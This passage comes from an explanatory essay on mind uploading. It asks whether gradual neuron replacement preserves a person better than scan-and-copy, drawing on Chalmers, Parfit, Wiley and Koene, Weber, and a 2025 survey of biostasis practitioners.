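| Surgeons also rejoin the living hemispheres | Two, one living and one artificial |
| The body dies | One, artificial |

Research Features describes the living hemispheres dying before engineers join the artificial ones. In that order, there would never be three minds, but for a time there would be two artificial minds, each with a claim to be C.

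If C is a human organism, C dies with the body. If C is a mind, there are several candidates for which mind it is. They can't all be C, because then they would all be the same mind, yet one can die while the others live. The post's answer to whether C survives is "Maybe. Yes, and also no." It compares the case to an early embryo that splits into identical twins, which happens in about one in 200 cases, and where there is also no clear answer to whether the original embryo survives.

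It suggests asking instead whether what matters to C continues, a question from the philosopher Derek Parfit. On some views it does, provided C's consciousness continues without a break and the minds left at the end share C's memories, preferences and ways of thinking. Watanabe's procedure would preserve only the memories C had recalled in time, and his test could not confirm that C's consciousness had continued.

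## Whether gradual replacement preserves the person better than copying

Even if a patient knew that every component would pass every test, and that the finished emulation would be conscious and remember their whole life, they could still ask whether the person who wakes up will be them or someone new with their memories. Many people think that a person survives gradual replacement, but that scan-and-copy kills the person and leaves a copy. If they are right, staging has an advantage besides catching errors.

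The dispute is about numerical identity, or being one and the same thing. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, distinguishes this from being exactly alike. Two white billiard balls may be exactly alike, but they are still two balls. If someone paints one red, it looks different but is still the same ball. Everyone agrees that a perfect copy would be exactly like the patient.

### The case for the common view

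In *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from a 2010 article, Chalmers gives an argument for each half of the common view. In the argument against copying, a scanner copies Dave without harming him, so there are now two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in a computer. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and keeps Dave's house and friends. If DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave.

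*The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2016) quotes another objection to copying, from the philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider. An ordinary object passes through the places in between when it moves, but in scan-and-copy the person would have to jump from the brain to the computer. This objection is weaker than it looks, because some things do move without passing through the places in between, as when a university moves to another town by decree.

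Chalmers argues that gradual replacement preserves the person, using a case in which surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. Dave seems to survive the first month, and whoever is there after each month seems to survive the next. If each is the same person as the one before, the person at the end is Dave. Anyone who denies this has to say in which month he died. If they pick one, Chalmers divides that month's work into smaller steps, until they have to say that replacing a single neuron killed him. In that case, the ordinary death of neurons might be killing people without anyone noticing.

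Chalmers strengthens the argument by keeping Dave awake throughout:

1. Replacing a few neurons doesn't interrupt consciousness, so it continues from each moment to the next.
2. It therefore continues through the whole process.
3. There is then a single stream of consciousness from beginning to end.
4. If there is a single stream, the original person survives.

Even the philosophers who made these arguments don't fully hold the common view. Chalmers is confident that gradual replacement is the safest method and fairly confident that people would survive it, but he also leans towards thinking they would survive destructive copying. Corabi and Schneider doubt that people would survive either. Goldwater (2021) reports in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that they expect even a slow transfer to include a "dramatic moment" when the computer assembles the data and a new being begins. Chalmers replied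 that there is no such moment if the neurons are replaced one at a time, which seems right for procedures in which each component joins a working brain.

The awake version supports the common view's claim that gradual replacement works, but not its claim that copying fails, because people also survive breaks in consciousness. They sleep, and surgeons sometimes cool patients until their brain activity stops. Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, points out that nobody treats patients who recover from such cooling as new people. Defenders of the common view therefore do better to rely on the brain's continued existence, since the same brain remains throughout the cooling.

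### Is copying the same as replacing every neuron at once?

Wiley and Koene argue that either both gradual replacement and scan-and-copy preserve the person or neither does. They connect the two through an imaginary procedure, instant replacement. It uses microscopic artificial neurons, much like the nanoscale devices Koene described in 2006, but a master switch makes them all take over at the same moment. They compare this procedure first with scan-and-copy and then with gradual replacement.

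The first comparison assumes that scan-and-copy ends with a physical brain of artificial neurons, atom for atom identical to the one produced by gradual replacement. The scanners also freeze the original at the moment when the switch would have been flipped. The obvious remaining difference is that one artificial brain is in the patient's head and the other is across the room.

But instant replacement also moves each cell's work, by 10 to 100 micrometres, because an artificial neuron can't occupy the same space as the living one. If the patient survives a move of that size but not one of several metres, survival must either stop at some distance or diminish gradually with it. A sharp limit would be arbitrary. A gradual change would be stranger still, since two identical brains could then contain different proportions of the original person merely because one was built further away.

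Wiley and Koene add that the jumps total hundreds or even thousands of kilometres. For 86 billion neurons the sum is 860 to 8,600 kilometres, but it doesn't help their case, because each jump covers only 10 to 100 micrometres and nothing travels the whole distance.

The argument about distance is convincing without the sum, but its conclusion also depends on the premise that nothing else about the two procedures matters to survival. A defender of the common view can reject that premise because instant replacement changes the parts of an existing thing, while scan-and-copy makes a new thing from information about the old one.

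Goldwater compares uploading to faxing a letter, which sends the information on the page and leaves the paper behind. Replacing every fibre in the sheet, quickly or slowly, wouldn't send the letter anywhere. Goldwater concludes that gradual replacement isn't uploading, so surviving it is no evidence that anyone could survive being copied.

Whether copying preserves something also depends on what kind of thing it is. A novel survives as long as one copy does, but a photograph of a painting doesn't preserve the painting. Goldwater argues that scan-and-copy can preserve people only if they are like novels, in which case a person could have as many instances as a book has copies. Most theories of personal identity treat people as more like paintings.

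The distinction between gradual replacement and copying is less clear in a real transfer, because engineers build each component from recordings of the tissue and so copy its information one piece at a time. Chalmers and Shanahan both describe a version of gradual replacement that moves the processing to an external computer. By the end, the processing happens on that computer, although nobody sent a complete copy at any point.

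If a brain is like a painting, gradual replacement may not preserve the person any better than copying does. Suppose a restorer replaced a portrait one square centimetre at a time with perfect imitations. After the last square, many people would call the portrait a copy, though they might call a ship rebuilt plank by plank the same ship. Someone who defends gradual replacement by rejecting the comparison with a painting still has to explain why a brain is more like the ship.

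Another way to reject it is to hold that people are living organisms. Weber notes in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* that on the standard version of this view the brain isn't essential, so a patient could survive losing it if the rest of the body stayed alive. Scan-and-copy would be fatal because it presumably destroys the whole organism. But the view gives gradual replacement no advantage over instant replacement, and the patient would still die when the body did.

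### Does the speed of replacement matter?

Wiley and Koene's second comparison varies the speed of replacement. Replacing a brain in 100 days would mean replacing about 10,000 neurons a second, and doing it in one day about a million. Chalmers makes a similar argument, speeding the process up from years to hours, minutes and seconds. If a patient survives the slow version but not the instant one, there must again be either a sharp limit or a range of speeds at which the patient partly survives. Wiley and Koene find both implausible and prefer the simpler theory that speed makes no difference to survival.

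This comparison depends on the premise that the rate at which something's parts change can't affect whether it continues to exist. Weber rejects the premise because people don't accept it for ordinary objects. A car that gets new parts over many years is still the same car, but if a garage threw away every part overnight and built the same model from new ones, the owner would have a new car.

Weber explains this by immanent causation, which means that a thing's earlier states cause its own later ones. A statue is round today because it was round yesterday. If one of Michelangelo's statues crumbled and someone later put the same matter back in the same arrangement, the result would be a replica, because the chain of causes within the statue had broken.

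In gradual replacement, each new part joins a system made mostly of established parts, and after a while it becomes an established part itself. Weber illustrates this with an object of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become established. Replacing one part per unit leaves 97 established parts at any time, replacing five leaves 85 and replacing ten leaves 70. If the whole replacement takes a time T and each part needs a time τ to become established, the established share is

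1 − τ/T, as long as T is longer than τ.

In an instant replacement the share is zero. Weber concludes that the old brain is destroyed and a different one takes its place.

This is a good reason to doubt the second comparison, but a patient still wouldn't know how slow the transfer needs to be. Weber suggests that artificial neurons become established by taking part in the brain's activity, but doesn't say how long that takes. If it takes one second, a transfer lasting an hour keeps the established share above 99.9%. If it takes a month, a transfer lasting 100 weeks keeps the share at about 96%, and one lasting a day reduces it to zero.

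Weber's view also suggests that control has to be handed over slowly, but that tissue needn't be removed slowly. Surgeons could leave idle tissue in place as a backup until the end without reducing the patient's chance of survival. A substitution test of the whole brain would be more worrying, because if none of the components had been in control before, switching them all on together would be an instant replacement. On Weber's view, this might be fatal even if the patient reported nothing unusual.

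Weber accepts that survival may be indeterminate at some speeds, but thinks this is no worse than the vagueness of words like "heap", where no single grain of sand makes the difference. Wiley and Koene had anticipated this comparison. They object that everyone agrees a large mound is a heap and a single grain isn't, whereas people dispute whether survival differs at all between the fastest and slowest replacements. It is fair to ask for an independent reason to think it does. Weber's reason is immanent causation, and another is that Dave's original is left unharmed.

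The car example may be weaker evidence than Weber thinks. Chalmers finds it plausible that a ship would still be the same ship if its planks were replaced within minutes. He suspects that such questions are partly about how people choose to use words, though few people believe this about whether they themselves would die.

### Parfit's physical spectrum

Perhaps the question has no answer in some of these cases. *A Response* (Parfit, 1987) summarises the Physical Spectrum, a range of operations Parfit imagined in which doctors replace different proportions of his cells with exact duplicates. If they replace 1%, the resulting person is clearly him, but if they replace all of them, most people would say that the result is someone else. In between, they might replace half his cells, or nine tenths.

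The operations in the spectrum are alternatives that differ in how much they replace at once, whereas the 100 months of Dave's transfer happen one after another. A staged transfer repeats the 1% operation 100 times, so no step comes from the middle of the range, although none of the original cells remain at the end.

If there is always a definite answer to whether the person is Parfit, then somewhere on the spectrum a few cells must make the difference between life and death for him. Parfit rejects this and says that in the middle cases, whether the person is him is an "empty question". On his view, anyone who knows which cells the doctors will replace already knows everything that will happen, and "it will be me" and "it will be someone just like me" describe the same events.

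He compares this to a club that stops meeting. Years later, some people start a club with the same name and rules. Someone could ask whether it is the same club or a new one exactly like it, but most people would see that there is nothing more to discover.

Parfit admits this is hard to believe about oneself. If the person who wakes up will be in pain, it seems either I will feel that pain or I won't. He thinks this intuition comes from a false belief that survival is a deep further fact, beyond the physical and psychological connections between a person's earlier and later life. He says the belief returns whenever he forgets the arguments against it.

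If Parfit is right, a patient shouldn't choose gradual replacement over copying just to make sure that they, rather than a replica, wake up. Both methods would preserve the memories, character and intentions that he thinks matter. He also concludes that ordinary survival is no better than being destroyed and replicated.

*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* turns this into an objection to uploading in general. The usual reason for wanting to survive makes sense only if identity is a further fact, but the usual reason for thinking uploading is possible assumes that it isn't. Parfit's distinction between two kinds of concern partly answers this objection. People fear death directly, but they also want to finish their work and look after those they love. The second concern doesn't depend on a further fact, and a good copy could satisfy it.

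### Branching identity

Wiley and Koene prefer a different answer, branching identity, which allows one person to continue as two. On this view, BioDave and DigiDave are equally genuine continuations of Dave. Wiley compares this to a cell dividing into two, where neither new cell is the original or the copy.

The usual objection, which also applies to Watanabe's procedure, is that two separate minds can't both be the same person. Wiley avoids this by treating identity as running only backwards in time. BioDave and DigiDave both used to be Dave, but it doesn't follow that they are now the same person. Wiley therefore thinks it is a mistake to ask which of them Dave will become.

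This view has the advantage of treating DigiDave the same way whether or not the original is destroyed. It also weakens the first argument for the common view, which assumed that only BioDave could be Dave. But a patient deciding whether to have the operation has to think about the future. If one of the two will wake up in severe pain, telling the patient that both will remember having been them isn't much help.

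Gradual replacement can produce duplicates, just as scanning can. If surgeons kept all the removed tissue alive and reassembled it, there would be two candidates for being the original person. Wiley and Koene make the similar point that in-place replacement can leave the biological brain unharmed. The possibility of duplicates therefore can't by itself show that gradual replacement is better than copying.

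Branching would matter in practice because a branch becomes a separate person once its experiences differ. If builders refit a stored scan by running 20 faulty emulations and deleting each one, all 20 could be continuations of the patient. A shadow test could also create a branch if it covered the whole brain and the emulation's state drifted from the living brain's. A shadow test of one region presumably wouldn't, which gives staging a moral advantage even if the patient survives equally well by either route.

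### What practitioners believe

People who work on preserving bodies and brains for possible future revival have a practical interest in the question. For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 46 people in the field between April and June 2025 and received 22 replies. Most respondents did research, and many also worked in clinical care or administration.

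Respondents were asked about "the idea of whole brain emulation as a revival option for yourself" and told to assume it was done as well as possible. Those not interested in preservation for themselves were asked to imagine how someone they knew who had signed up would answer. The answer options concerned whether emulation would "be revival and allow for continuity of experience".

| Answer | Respondents |
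|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect that it would | 13 (59%) |
| Lean towards thinking it would | 3 (14%) |
| Unsure | 1 (5%) |
| Lean towards thinking it would not | 1 (5%) |
| Mostly or fully expect that it would not | 4 (18%) |

Of the 22 respondents, 73% at least leaned towards survival. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from about 52% to 87%, and this sample wasn't random. McKenzie and colleagues recruited respondents through their own networks and a conference, and warn that people in the field are likely to be optimistic about it. The researchers also cite an earlier survey of cryonicists, in which only about half thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

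The survey question was about reviving a preserved brain, which would normally mean scanning and copying it. The answers show that many practitioners reject the common view that copying fails to preserve the person. The survey did not cover whether gradual replacement would be better, so it doesn't show what they think of that method.

Philosophers are more divided. Surveys have asked them whether a person survives teletransportation, in which a machine destroys the person's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere from new matter. Chalmers reports that in 2009, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% the view that the person dies. McKenzie and colleagues report 35% for survival and 40% for death in a later survey.

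One respondent to the biostasis survey remarked that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would be glad to have survived, while one of a sceptic would be unhappy to learn that it was an emulation. Asking emulated people whether they survived would therefore mostly reveal what they believed before they were emulated.

### What is left for engineering to decide

Wiley and Koene set engineering aside by assuming that both procedures work perfectly. Even if their argument succeeds, it only removes one reason for doing a transfer in stages and gives no reason against it. Staging would then have to be justified by its ability to detect errors and let surgeons reverse a bad step.

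A procedure can also preserve continuity but not fidelity, or the reverse. Gradual replacement with poor components might preserve the person in Weber's sense while destroying most of their memories, as dementia can. On the same view, an excellent copy might be someone else even if it kept every memory, so a patient who cares about both continuity and fidelity has to weigh them against each other.

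The invented numbers from the earlier worked example show how this might go. With harm from surgery included, the staged route had a 58% chance of technical success, and scan-and-copy had 61% if refitting repaired half of the faults. Someone who thinks both routes preserve the person equally well should slightly prefer scan-and-copy. Now take someone who is 90% confident that people survive gradual replacement but only 50% confident about copying. Their chance of surviving with a sound emulation is

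0.58 × 0.9 ≈ 0.52 for the staged route, and 0.61 × 0.5 ≈ 0.31 for scan-and-copy.

Someone who prefers copying would switch to gradual replacement once their confidence that copying preserves the person fell below about 95% of their confidence that gradual replacement does. When the technical odds are close, even a mild doubt about copying can therefore decide the choice. But such a doubt isn't enough to justify gradual replacement if it is as dangerous as today's brain surgery repeated 1,000 times.

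A patient who chooses gradual replacement because they distrust copying would, to be consistent, have to avoid being copied afterwards too. Moving the finished emulation to a new computer, or restoring it from a backup after an accident, would be scan-and-copy. The patient would have to stay in the same hardware and have it repaired piece by piece, giving up much of the safety that attracts people to emulation.
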